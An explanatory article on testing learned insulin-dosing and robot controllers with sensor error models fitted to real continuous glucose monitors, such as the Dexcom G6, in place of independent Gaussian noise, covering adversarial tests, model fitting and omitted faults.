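# Testing learned controllers with measured sensor faults instead of random noise

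## Controllers, sensors and the usual noise test

A learned controller is a program that chooses actions from sensor readings, using rules it learned from data or trial and error instead of a formula written by an engineer. Researchers have trained such programs to move robot arms, make simulated animals run and dose insulin. No sensor is exactly right, so developers test how much worse a controller performs when its readings contain errors. The usual test adds independent random noise to every reading. But real sensors drift, lag, read too high for days or stop reporting, and one bad production batch can put the same defect into many devices. Some researchers therefore measure a sensor's errors against a more accurate instrument and test the controller with errors of that kind.

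### The glucose loop

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which harms health over the years, while too much can lower it enough to cause coma or death. A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a worn sensor that estimates blood glucose every few minutes from the fluid under the skin. In automated dosing, a controller uses that estimate to set a dose, a pump delivers the insulin, and glucose responds over the following hours. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's doses affect the readings it later receives.

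In a closed loop, a sensor error also affects later readings, because the controller acts on it. Suppose the CGM shows 180 mg/dL when true glucose is 120. The controller doses insulin for the higher value, true glucose falls, and later readings reflect that fall.

Most commercial systems use a formula at this point. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, name proportional-integral-derivative control as the most common one; it computes the dose from the present distance to a target, the accumulated distance and the rate of change. They replaced the formula with a neural network and trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each and adjusts itself to collect more. The aim is a policy $\pi$, a function from states to actions, that maximises

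$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $R$ the reward and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Fox and colleagues' network receives the last four hours of CGM readings and insulin doses, 48 of each, and outputs a dose every five minutes. Its reward is the negative of a risk score that assigns equal risk to 70 and 280 mg/dL, because low glucose becomes dangerous faster than high glucose. Since every reward is negative, a policy could improve its total by pushing the patient's glucose to an extreme, which ended the episode early. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty of 100,000 for any run that went below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL.

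Another common way to train a controller is imitation, in which the program copies an expert's recorded decisions. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, trained networks on 200 human demonstrations for each of two simulated robot tasks, one of which was picking up and placing a can. A similar approach in insulin dosing replaces an existing dosing algorithm with a small neural network that gives nearly the same doses. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a pilot trial of one such network, AIDANET, in six adults. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of its small doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's. In another pilot trial, reported in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a neural network kept glucose between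 70 and 180 mg/dL for 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the established algorithm, and needed a sixth of the computation.

Reinforcement learning programs learn from their mistakes, and letting an untrained one make them on a patient would be unsafe. Fox and colleagues therefore used the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for how the liver and gut supply glucose and how injected insulin removes it. Their version has 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults), and they randomized the number, size and timing of meals. The experiments covered more than 2.1 million simulated hours, or about 240 years.

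The true state is more valuable for testing. In this simulator it consists of thirteen numbers, from which the program computes the CGM reading. A tester can introduce an exactly known error between true glucose and the controller, then rerun the same patient and meals with a different error. Fox and colleagues also trained an "oracle" controller that receives the true state directly. They used it, in a comparison no clinic can run, as a rough upper limit on what any controller working from readings could achieve.

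### Error, noise and fault

Sensor error is the reading minus the true value, $e_t = y_t - x_t$, where $y_t$ is the glucose reading at time $t$ and $x_t$ is the true glucose. Random noise is an error drawn independently at each reading, usually from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). A sensor fault is an error that has a physical cause and is structured or lasting, such as drift, a constant offset or a stuck reading.

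*Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026), a paper on a robot hand, tests both kinds of error in one experiment. One test adds zero-mean Gaussian noise to the estimated state. The other adds the same noise plus a shift that stays constant for the whole episode, such as a misaligned coordinate frame or a badly estimated camera parameter would produce. With noise alone, performance stayed above 60% at a standard deviation of 3 cm, three times the level used in training. On a task with a syringe, larger shifts made the policy perform worse than a baseline that used only the hand's sense of its own position. Good performance under noise therefore does not necessarily carry over to constant shifts. Because both errors are synthetic, the experiment does not show how often a real camera would produce shifts that large.

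A CGM reading can contain several errors at once. The diabetes testbed in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates a monitor that starts from a smoothed version of blood glucose, which lags behind the true value. It then applies a slowly changing scale factor between 0.9 and 1.1, adds Gaussian noise, occasionally repeats an old value in place of a missing one, and limits readings to between 40 and 400 mg/dL. Only the Gaussian part is random noise in the sense used here. A scale factor near 1.1 turns a true 150 mg/dL into 165, and because the factor changes slowly, it also makes the next reading, five minutes later, about 10% too high.

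### The standard test

The usual robustness test keeps the Gaussian part and leaves out the rest:

$$y_t = x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

with a new, independent $\varepsilon_t$ at every step. The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. At $\sigma = 10$ mg/dL and a true glucose of 120, about two readings in three fall between 110 and 130. In the multiplicative form the noise grows with the quantity measured:

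$$y_t = x_t\,(1 + \sigma z_t), \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fraction of the glucose value, so $\sigma = 0.1$ gives a standard deviation of 7 mg/dL at a glucose of 70 mg/dL and 18 mg/dL at 180 mg/dL.

The additive test is still common practice. In *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, You, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that favours regular, repetitive movement, which they expected to make controllers less sensitive to disturbance. To check, they added Gaussian noise to the observations of trained policies on eight simulated tasks, including a walker, a running cheetah and a hopper, at five values of $\sigma$ from 0.02 to 0.1. They ran 20 training seeds, with 30 evaluation runs each, and divided the scores on each task by the best method's score so that they could average across tasks. Their method scored highest overall, but on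 the cheetah task it did no better under observation noise than stripped-down versions of itself.

*CAPE* (Ali, Arrafi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulated racing cars, uses the multiplicative form. It perturbs position, heading, velocities and turning rate with noise proportional to each quantity's current size, raised from 0 to 5% in half-point steps. The controllers are conventional, but some plan ahead using a learned model of the car's dynamics. Proportional noise is an odd choice for position, because a car two metres from the origin of the map gets twice the error of a car one metre away, although moving the origin would change nothing about the sensor. *CAPE* also includes one lasting sensor error, a bias in the motion sensor that wanders as a random walk. However, it applies this bias together with a steering delay, crosswind and a mismatched car model, so the scores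 do not isolate the bias's effect.

Other recent papers use the same method. *HypEMBER* (2026) compares five reinforcement learning agents, all trained without noise, by increasing the Gaussian noise on their observations in steps. Gu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, Robust Gymnasium, applies Gaussian noise to the simulated cheetah at standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15. *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances* (2026) adds one Gaussian term to a robot's twelve-number state. Its reported success rate over the last 400 of 2,000 episodes was 98.7% without noise, 97.4% at $\sigma = 0.02$, 62.0% at 0.1 and 32.8% at 0.2.

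People keep using this test partly because it is easy to implement. It takes a line of code between the simulator and the controller, and requires no new physics or data from a device. *CORE-RL* (2026), an evaluation method for policies whose inner workings the tester cannot inspect, gives this reason for injecting noise into the true state. The test also has a single parameter. *CORE-RL* varies one noise intensity for sensing and another for actuation, and the results form a surface that is easy to read. Two laboratories that use the same simulator and the same $\sigma$ can compare their numbers directly.

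Independent Gaussian errors are also convenient for theory. Malili derives a formula for how strongly an imitation policy responds to a noisy position reading, compared with a policy trained on clean ones:

$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V + s^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the noise in training and $V$ the variance of the error left when the policy infers the object's position from the robot's own state alone. After one calibration of $V$, the formula predicted ten further sensitivities with a mean error of 0.025. A test that supports predictions this exact is worth having, even though all the noise in the study was synthetic.

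The test does not link $\sigma$ to any sensor. The values 0.02, 0.1 and 0.15 are round numbers, not measurements from an instrument, so readers must decide for themselves what counts as "robust". The assembly paper counts its results at 0.1 and even 0.2 as evidence of robustness, although two attempts in three failed at 0.2. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which discusses the cheetah tests of Gu and colleagues, warns that robustness to one tested change does not ensure robustness to others, even within the same component. It recommends that any claim of robustness specify which changes were tested.

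### Random, worst-case and measured errors

Testing a controller with randomly drawn sensor errors measures how its performance declines, on average, as readings become less precise. This is useful for a sensor whose errors are independent from one reading to the next.

A tester with an attacker in mind, or with a low tolerance for surprises, will want the worst case instead. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this approach its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. An adversary $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with a false one, $\nu(s)$, which must lie in a permitted set $B(s)$ around the truth; bounded sensor error is one of their examples. The controller acts on the false state while the world moves on from the true one. Its score is

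$$\min_{\nu:\ \nu(s)\in B(s)}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

the expected reward under the most damaging adversary allowed. The question here is how bad things can get if no error exceeds the bound.

Random errors and deliberate attacks can give very different test results at the same bound. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) tested controllers for simulated bodies against both uniform random errors and several attacks, some of them trained by reinforcement learning to do as much harm as possible. PPO and SAC are two standard training algorithms, and VALT-EPS-SAC is one of the paper's own methods.

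| Task and training method | Reward, no errors | Random errors within the bound | Worst attack within the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 5,917 | 5,674 | −128 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 10,985 | 6,411 | −51 |
| HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS-SAC | 6,027 | 5,900 | 4,647 |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,199 | 3,213 | 2,979 |
| Ant, SAC | 6,583 | 996 | −1,953 |

The PPO cheetah loses 4% of its reward under random errors and all of it under the worst attack, so the random test alone would make it look robust. The size of this gap depends on the robot. The hopper loses little reward under either kind of error, while random errors alone ruin the ant's performance.

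Attacks of this sort find a lower score, but a stronger attack might find one lower still. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, work from the other side and compute a floor that no permitted attack can break, for a policy with Gaussian noise deliberately added to its input. Their limit applies to the whole episode:

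$$\left(\sum_t \lVert\delta_t\rVert_p^p\right)^{1/p} \le \epsilon,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the error at step $t$ and $p$ sets how the errors add up. This suits an attacker with limited means better than it suits a faulty sensor. Take $p = 2$ and a CGM that reads 10 mg/dL too high all day, at 288 readings. The offset uses up a budget of $10\sqrt{288}$, about 170 mg/dL, and a guarantee that covers it must also cover a single reading that is wrong by 170.

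Worst-case testing covers every real fault only if the error bound is wide enough. A CGM stuck at 150 mg/dL while glucose falls to 60 is wrong by 90, so passing an adversarial test with a bound of 20 does not show that a controller can handle that fault. A bound of 90 includes the stuck sensor, but it also includes many error sequences that no sensor would produce, and a controller that withstands them all may have to dose too cautiously to be of much use. Worst-case tests can also miss faults that change over time. Zhang and colleagues assume a fixed adversary that depends only on the current state, which permits a constant offset but not a drift that grows over a week.

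Researchers can measure errors on real sensors instead of guessing the errors' size and shape. They record the sensor alongside a much more accurate instrument, whose reading (the reference measurement) they treat as the true value, and subtract one reading from the other. They can then replay the errors in a simulator or use them to estimate the parameters of an error model. A developer can use such a test to find out how often and how badly a controller will fail with the sensor it will use. The result applies to that sensor under the conditions of the recording, and getting it takes much more work than choosing $\sigma$, because someone first has to collect the paired readings.

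## How an error model is fitted to a real sensor

The sensor maker Dexcom collected paired readings of this kind for its G6, a CGM released in 2018 that reports glucose every five minutes for ten days. Vettoretti, Battocchio and colleagues (2019) fitted an error model to these readings in *Development of an Error Model for a Factory-Calibrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensor*.

The G6 is factory-calibrated, meaning that the manufacturer sets the conversion from electric current to glucose once and the wearer does not have to correct it with fingerstick measurements. Most earlier sensors needed such a correction about every 12 hours, and their error models covered only the time between two corrections. Without these corrections, a G6 that reads 10% high on Monday may still do so on Thursday, so its error model has to cover all ten days.

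### The reference curve

The recordings came from 141 adults with type 1 diabetes, 36 of whom wore two sensors, giving 177 recordings. The participants attended three 12-hour clinic sessions, near the beginning, middle and end of the sensor's life. Staff adjusted meals and insulin to drive glucose high and low, and measured blood glucose every 15 minutes with a laboratory analyser. Vettoretti and colleagues kept 79 recordings. Most of those they dropped had their last session on day 7 instead of day 10. The first session was on day 1, when CGMs tend to be least stable, in only 18 of the 79 recordings, and on day 2 in the other 61.

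The G6 produces three readings for every blood sample, and each reading needs a true value to compare with. The researchers therefore drew a smooth curve through the blood samples, with one value per minute, by minimising

$$\sum_j \big(r_j - x(t_j)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k \big(x_k - 2x_{k-1} + x_{k-2}\big)^2,$$

where $r_j$ is the blood sample taken at time $t_j$ and $x$ is the curve. The first sum grows when the curve misses the samples, the second when it bends sharply. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother curve that follows the samples less closely. The researchers chose the value of $\lambda$ that made the data most probable, on the assumption that the analyser's own errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2%, or 3 mg/dL at a glucose of 150. Where two blood samples lay more than 20 minutes apart, they did not trust the curve and left out the CGM readings in between.

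From here on, the curve is treated as true glucose, so any error in it is attributed to the sensor. If the curve cuts off the top of a sharp peak after a meal, a sensor that tracked the peak correctly will appear to read too high.

### Delay, calibration and noise

The model has three parts. One is the delay between blood and the fluid under the skin, where the sensor sits. With $x(t)$ for blood glucose and $g(t)$ for tissue glucose,

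$$\tau\,\frac{dg}{dt} = x(t) - g(t).$$

When blood glucose is steady, blood and tissue glucose are equal. When blood glucose changes at a constant rate, tissue glucose trails it by $\tau$ times that rate. If $\tau$ is 4 minutes and blood glucose falls by 2 mg/dL per minute, tissue glucose is 8 mg/dL higher than blood glucose. One equation in the article appears to have the two swapped, which would make blood glucose the delayed quantity. The full model, later in the same article, has them in the right order.

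The sensor then converts tissue glucose into a reading with an imperfect gain $a(t)$ and offset $b(t)$, which is the calibration error. Noise $v(t)$ comes on top:

$$y(t) = a(t)\,g(t) + b(t) + v(t).$$

The researchers did not know in advance how gain and offset change over ten days, so they tried five forms for each: a constant, a straight line, a quadratic, a cubic, and an exponential that starts at one value and levels off at another. For each sensor and each of the 25 combinations, they searched by computer for the $\tau$ and coefficients that gave the smallest sum of squared differences between the model and the readings.

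A more flexible curve can always fit at least as well, so the smallest sum alone would favour the most complicated model. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) charges for each added coefficient:

$$\text{BIC} = n \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + (N_p + 1)\ln n,$$

where $n$ is the number of readings, RSS the sum of squared differences and $N_p$ the number of calibration coefficients; the extra 1 is for $\tau$. The lowest value wins. Three full sessions produce about 430 readings, and at that number a further coefficient has to reduce the RSS by about 1.4% to pay for itself.

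The formula assumes that the remaining errors are independent, but CGM errors are correlated. Twelve similar errors in an hour contain less information than twelve unrelated ones, and treating them as unrelated would make unnecessary coefficients look worth including. Vettoretti and colleagues therefore filtered the correlation out of the errors before computing the RSS.

Every combination in which gain or offset changed over time did better than keeping both constant. A quadratic gain with either a constant or a linear offset did best, and the researchers chose the constant offset because it was simpler. They suggest that the exponential did worse because it can only rise or only fall.

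The quadratic deserves some caution because its three coefficients are just enough to match the average gain in each of three sessions. Many sensors' gain differed between sessions, but nobody took blood samples from day 5 to day 9, so the data don't show how it changed during that time. A sudden jump on day 7 could produce much the same fit as a gentle curve.

For the noise, the candidates were autoregressive models, in which each error depends on the ones just before it. Going from one previous error to two improved the BIC for most sensors, and going to three did not. The complete model is

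$$y(t) = (a_0 + a_1 t + a_2 t^2)\,g(t) + b_0 + v(t),$$

$$v_k = \alpha_1 v_{k-1} + \alpha_2 v_{k-2} + w_k,$$

with $t$ in days since insertion, $k$ counting the five-minute readings, and $w_k$ a fresh, independent random draw with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.

### Estimating the parameters in one step or two

Earlier work estimated the delay $\tau$ and the calibration first, then fitted the noise model to the residuals. This method is simple, but it estimates $\tau$ as if slowly varying noise were a series of independent errors, so the estimate can shift to fit the noise. For 14 of the 79 sensors, it put $\tau$ below one minute, which makes little physiological sense.

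Vettoretti and colleagues also estimated everything at once. If $d_k$ is the difference between reading $k$ and the value that delay and calibration predict, the one-step method minimises

$$\sum_k \big(d_k - \alpha_1 d_{k-1} - \alpha_2 d_{k-2}\big)^2$$

over all the parameters together, and rejects values of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ that would let the noise grow without limit. The number of sensors with a delay below one minute fell from 14 to 7.

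| Parameter | Two-step: median [quartiles] | One-step: median [quartiles] |
|---|---|---|
| Delay $\tau$ (min) | 3.10 [1.66 to 5.91] | 3.78 [2.39 to 5.96] |
| Initial gain $a_0$ | 0.95 [0.87 to 1.03] | 0.95 [0.86 to 1.03] |
| Linear change in gain $a_1$ (per day) | 0.002 [−0.034 to 0.027] | 0.004 [−0.035 to 0.031] |
| Quadratic change in gain $a_2$ (per day²) | 0.000 [−0.003 to 0.003] | 0.000 [−0.003 to 0.003] |
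| Offset $b_0$ (mg/dL) | 7.30 [2.67 to 10.67] | 6.35 [2.37 to 10.51] |
| Noise coefficient $\alpha_1$ | 1.30 [1.17 to 1.37] | 1.30 [1.15 to 1.37] |
| Noise coefficient $\alpha_2$ | −0.46 [−0.53 to −0.33] | −0.42 [−0.53 to −0.30] |
| Random part of noise $\sigma$ (mg/dL) | 3.20 [2.48 to 3.88] | 3.19 [2.47 to 3.85] |

The two methods fit the readings almost equally well, with average root-mean-square differences of 3.27 and 3.23 mg/dL. They differ in how they divide the error among the three parts and how precisely they estimate each part. The one-step method estimated $\alpha_2$ to within 10% for 95% of sensors, compared with 30% for the earlier method. However, it estimated $a_1$ that precisely for 41% of sensors, compared with 92% for the earlier method.

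A new sensor with the median gain and offset is close to correct. It reads 73 mg/dL when tissue glucose is 70, and 177 when it is 180. The variation between sensors matters more. A quarter of them had an initial gain of 0.86 or less, so with the median offset they would read 161 or lower at a tissue glucose of 180.

The value of $\sigma$ describes only the new part of each error, and most of the previous error carries over. With the median coefficients, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 8.7 mg/dL. Neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.92, and errors 15 minutes apart have a correlation of 0.62. A tester who used the $\sigma$ of 3.19 in the usual independent-noise test would therefore use noise less than half as large as the G6 model's. The fit of 3.2 mg/dL is so close to $\sigma$ that it appears to measure how well the model predicts a reading given the two preceding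 errors, rather than how far the sensor is from the truth.

Vettoretti and colleagues used one set of recordings both to choose the model and to estimate it. They say it still needs to be validated on other G6 data.

### Drawing a virtual sensor

To use the model in a test, a program has to generate readings for a sensor that never existed:

1. Choose one value for each of the eight parameters and keep them for the sensor's whole life.
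2. At each reading, update tissue glucose from the simulated patient's blood glucose, $g_k = g_{k-1} + (1 - e^{-5/\tau})(x_k - g_{k-1})$. With $\tau$ at 3.78 minutes, each five-minute step closes 73% of the gap.
3. Multiply by the gain for the sensor's present age and add the offset.
4. Draw $w_k$, compute $v_k$ from the two previous errors, and add it.
5. Limit the result to the G6's range of 40 to 400 mg/dL and pass it to the controller.

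In a closed loop, this has to happen while the simulation runs, because the controller's dose changes the next $x_k$. The noise should also run for a few simulated hours before the first reading. If it starts from zero, the first readings will be too accurate.

If a simulator already computes tissue glucose, feeding that into the error model counts the delay twice. The noise coefficients hold only for readings five minutes apart, and their signs depend on the form of the equation. *Bayesian denoising algorithm dealing with colored, non-stationary noise in continuous glucose monitoring* (Camerlingo, Siviero and colleagues, 2023) reuses the G6 medians but lists them as −1.30 and 0.42, because its formula has a minus sign in front of the sum. In a formula without the minus sign, those numbers produce noise that alternates between positive and negative and keeps growing.

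The hardest choice is which parameter set to use in step 1. Using the medians gives every virtual patient the same nearly accurate sensor, so the controller is never tested on the sensor with a gain of 0.86.

Drawing each parameter separately from its own distribution can create sensors that could not exist. The upper quartiles of the two noise coefficients, 1.37 and −0.30, are not unusual on their own, but together they make the noise double about every 40 minutes without limit. The gain has a similar problem. With $a_1$ at its upper quartile of 0.031 and $a_2$ at its lower quartile of −0.003, a sensor's gain rises for some days and is back near its starting point on day 10. With $a_2$ at its upper quartile instead, the gain climbs from 0.95 to about 1.56, and a glucose of 120 reads as more than 190. A controller might fail that test without having any weakness that a real G6 would expose.

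The parameters fitted to one sensor should be kept together because a change in one can offset a change in another during fitting. The safest method is to pick one of the 79 fitted sensors at random and use all of its values. Readers cannot do this from the published table, which lists medians and quartiles for each parameter separately. Camerlingo and colleagues held the two noise coefficients at their medians and varied only the noise variance, between 4 and 16 mg²/dL² from one simulated trace to the next. This keeps the noise stable but gives every sensor the same correlation over time. In a second set of traces, they also let the variance change over time within each trace, since real CGM noise is worse at some hours than at others. The G6 model cannot reproduce this change because it uses a single $\sigma$.

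Even whole sets can miss rare defects. If one sensor in a hundred has a particular defect, a random sample of 79 sensors has a 45% chance of including none with that defect.

Lunn, Wei and Hovorka (2011), in *Fitting dynamic models with forcing functions*, fitted an error model to the Medtronic Guardian RT, an older CGM, using data from 12 children and adolescents. They estimated each person's parameters together with the distribution those parameters come from. A program can then simulate new sensors by drawing parameters from that distribution with their correlations intact. It can also allow for uncertainty about the distribution itself, which is considerable with 12 people. The approach produces sensors more extreme than any of the 12, but how extreme depends on the bell-shaped distributions the researchers assumed.

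### Is the correlation in the noise real?

Work on these models has largely been a debate over how to separate the three kinds of error. In *Analysis, Modeling, and Simulation of the Accuracy of Continuous Glucose Sensors*, Breton and Kovatchev (2008) studied Abbott's FreeStyle Navigator sensor. They recalibrated its readings after the fact, assumed the same fixed delay for everyone and described the remaining errors with an autoregressive model. Errors tended to be positive while glucose fell and negative while it rose, as expected from a delay, and each error depended strongly on the one before.

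Facchinetti, Sparacino and Cobelli (2010), in *Modeling the Error of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensor Data*, doubted that the method could establish that sensor errors are correlated over time. They simulated sensors with known errors and tried to recover those errors from the readings. Even when the true errors were independent, a small mistake in the recalibration or the delay made the recovered errors look correlated. For example, a gain that is 5% wrong leaves an error that rises and falls with glucose, and because glucose changes slowly, consecutive errors are similar.

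In the Guardian RT data, too, one source of error was mistaken for another. When Lunn and colleagues left calibration error out of their model, they estimated a typical delay of 36 minutes. After they allowed a new gain and offset at each calibration, the estimate fell to 16 minutes, close to the 15 they got by simply shifting one series against the other. When they then added autoregressive noise, the program placed the predicted curve at a steady distance from some people's readings and counted the entire gap as noise. To prevent this, they had to cap the correlation between neighbouring errors at 0.8. In another version, in which the noise could not influence the calibration, the correlation came out at 0.93. Both approaches are defensible, so the correlation partly reflects the modeller's decisions.

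Putting two sensors on the same person makes it possible to separate the error they share from the error specific to each. *Modeling the Error of the Medtronic Paradigm Veo Enlite Glucose Sensor* (Biagi, Ramkissoon and colleagues, 2017) used data from 37 eight-hour sessions in which 10 people wore two Enlite sensors, one on each side of the navel. The trial was designed to compare ways of dosing insulin after a meal, and the researchers noticed only later that its data suited an error model. After removing delay and calibration error, they treated the average of the two sensors' remaining errors as common noise and each sensor's difference from that average as its own noise. The median variance was 27.4 mg²/dL² for the common noise and 8.7 mg²/dL² for the sensor-specific noise.

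These numbers overstate the common part, because the average of two sensors still contains half the variance of each sensor's own noise. If the sensors' own errors are independent, the variances are nearer 19 for the common part and 17 for each sensor's own. About half of the noise is still common to both sensors. A fault in one sensor cannot cause this shared noise, so it must come from the body, the blood reference or an imperfect model of the delay. Both parts were autocorrelated, which suggests that the autocorrelation is not just an artefact of fitting, at least in the part that the sensors do not share.

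Separating the noise shared by both sensors from the noise specific to each matters a good deal for a design that averages two sensors. By these figures, averaging reduces the noise variance by about a quarter, whereas it would halve the variance if the two sensors' noise were independent. The separation hardly matters for a test with one sensor, since the controller receives the sum. The G6 model does not separate the two kinds of noise, because most of the people in its data wore one sensor.

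### How the models differ between sensors

Biagi and colleagues tested polynomials from constant to cubic for the gain and offset, and chose linear ones for both. A quadratic offset scored slightly higher, but the difference was well within the range expected by chance. The mean delay was 9.4 minutes, with a standard deviation of 6.5 minutes.

The Enlite's mean absolute relative difference, the average size of its error as a percentage of true glucose, was 11.7%. Calibration error alone produced a difference of 11.3%, noise 4.2% and delay 3.6%. These add up to more than 11.7% because the errors partly cancel. Calibration error was also the largest part in the three older Dexcom systems used for comparison. A robustness test that adds only noise therefore leaves out the largest source of error in all four systems.

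The Enlite fits also show that gain and offset are closely related. One sensor in twenty had an initial gain of 1.8 or more, and one in twenty had an offset of −91 mg/dL or less. Together, these two values turn a glucose of 120 mg/dL into a reading of 125. With the same gain and a high offset of 36, which is equally common, the reading would be 252. Errors that large would be hard to reconcile with an average calibration error of 11.3%.

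Only 160 of the 7,113 Enlite readings were taken when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, which is when insulin is most dangerous. The average error of those readings was 16.6%, compared with 12.6% in the normal range.

| Sensor | Reference data | Form of the calibration error | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian RT | 12 people, 19 hours each | New gain and offset after each calibration | 16.3 min (median) |
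| Dexcom SEVEN Plus | 19 people, 36 sessions of 9 hours | Linear gain and offset | 6.7 min (median) |
| Dexcom G4 Platinum | 36 people, 108 sessions of 12 hours | Linear on day 1, constant on days 4 and 7 | 9.7 min (mean) |
| Dexcom G4, research software | The same sessions | Linear on day 1, constant on days 4 and 7 | 7.7 min (mean) |
| Medtronic Enlite | 10 people, 37 sessions of 8 hours | Linear gain and offset | 9.4 min (mean) |
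| Dexcom G6 | 79 sensors, three 12-hour sessions each | Quadratic gain, constant offset | 3.8 min (median) |

The G6 model in the last row spans ten days, while the G4 models describe 12 hours at a time, so the quadratic does not mean that the G6 drifts more than the G4. The delays are not strictly comparable either, because the studies summarised them differently, and some involved pushing glucose to extremes while others involved only a meal.

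The two G4 rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same recordings processed by different software, and the change in software shortened the delay by two minutes. Vettoretti and colleagues cite an experiment with glucose tracers in which the body's own delay was around 11 minutes, nearly three times their figure for the G6. They suspect that better sensing and processing compensate for part of it. The fitted $\tau$ therefore describes the sensor together with its software, and a value taken from physiology or from an older sensor may be far off.

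The fitted parameters depend on the sensor's age as well as its brand. Between day 1 and day 4, the standard deviation of the G4 Platinum's gain fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and that of its offset fell from 56 to 16 mg/dL. A test that uses only the day-4 parameters omits the period when the sensor is least accurate.

### Sensors on sale now

According to Camerlingo and colleagues, the G6 was the only CGM on the market with a public statistical model of its noise as of late 2023. The Dexcom G7, Abbott's Libre 3 and Medtronic's Simplera are now also in use, but no comparable model fitted against blood measurements appears to be public for any of them. Developers who work with one of these sensors need their own paired readings. Using the G6 model instead would mean assuming that a different sensor has the same pattern of errors, which the table above gives little reason to expect.

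Manufacturers are better placed to fit an error model because they run the accuracy studies. Senseonics, which makes an implantable CGM, describes in a poster how it built an error model for in silico trials, using methods from the two research groups that began this work. Its checks are a reasonable template for others. Senseonics compared simulated and real sensors on the size of the error at different glucose levels and rates of change, the correlation between successive errors, and the share of readings within 15%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the reference.

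Researchers without blood samples can still compare one sensor with another. *GlucoPRISM* (2026), a method for transferring glucose models between patient groups, includes a generator fitted to people who wore a Dexcom and a Libre sensor on the same day. Fitting it to 374 pairs of recordings from 44 people gave an offset of −31 mg/dL between the brands. Refitting on resampled groups of people gave offsets between about −35 and −28 mg/dL, so the difference looks reliable. However, neither sensor is a reference measurement, so the data cannot show which one is wrong, or by how much.

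The same work reports two errors that could spoil any paired fit. The first was lining up paired recordings by their first reading, although they started at different times of day. In one example, this put the recordings more than an hour out of step and left a correlation of only 0.31. The second was using ordinary regression, which gave a slope of 0.674 because it treats one of the two sensors as exact. A method that allows for noise in both gave 0.878. A generator built on the lower slope would have made every rise and fall in glucose too small.

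Sensor errors can also be modelled without equations. *Simulating realistic continuous glucose monitor time series* (2025) describes a method that learns errors and gaps from existing CGM data and adds them to simulated glucose. The aim was to make forecasting programs perform on simulated patients as they do on real ones. With errors and gaps combined, the method came significantly closer to this than Gaussian noise with random dropout on every data set except the public OhioT1DM collection. However, a forecaster does not change the glucose it predicts, so the result does not show how well such errors would work in a closed-loop test.

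## Faults that the fitted model leaves out

Before fitting the G6 model, Vettoretti and colleagues deleted every reading at the limits of the sensor's range, 40 and 400 mg/dL, and excluded five sensors with less than 12 hours of data. Biagi and colleagues left out three Enlite sessions with signal loss. These choices are sensible for estimating a gain or a delay, because a missing reading contains no information about either. But a controller in daily use has to cope with the hours and sensors that the researchers excluded. Vettoretti and colleagues suggest extending their model to include temporary disconnections and compression artefacts, which are false readings caused by pressure on the sensor.

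### How cleaning makes a sensor look better

Deleting readings at the limits removes errors according to their size and direction. At a true glucose of 60 mg/dL, a sensor that reads 25 too low shows the minimum of 40, and the researchers delete that reading but keep the 85 from a sensor that reads 25 too high. At that glucose level, the remaining errors are smaller and more positive than the ones a controller would receive.

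The choice of sensors has a similar effect. The last clinic session was on day 10, so a sensor that failed on day 6 could not be one of the 79. If sensors become less accurate shortly before they fail, the fit reflects little of that decline.

Three 12-hour sessions also cover only 36 of the 240 hours that a sensor is worn. A fault that happens once in a sensor's life, at a random time, has a 15% chance of falling within a session. The chance is probably lower for faults that occur during sleep, because participants spent the sessions eating meals and giving blood every 15 minutes.

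The fitted model can leave out even a fault that occurs during a session. Suppose a sensor reads 50 mg/dL too low for half an hour, or 6 of about 430 readings. Fitting those errors as ordinary noise raises the standard deviation from 8.7 to roughly 10.5 mg/dL. The virtual sensor is then slightly noisier all the time, but it would hardly ever produce an error of 50 mg/dL, which is almost five standard deviations. A tester who wants to include the half-hour fault has to add it separately.

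### Dropout

Dropout means that readings fail to reach the controller. A lost radio connection can cause it, and so can the sensor's own software, which withholds readings when it detects too much noise or a sudden spike. Withholding them keeps some bad values from the controller but leaves it without an up-to-date reading.

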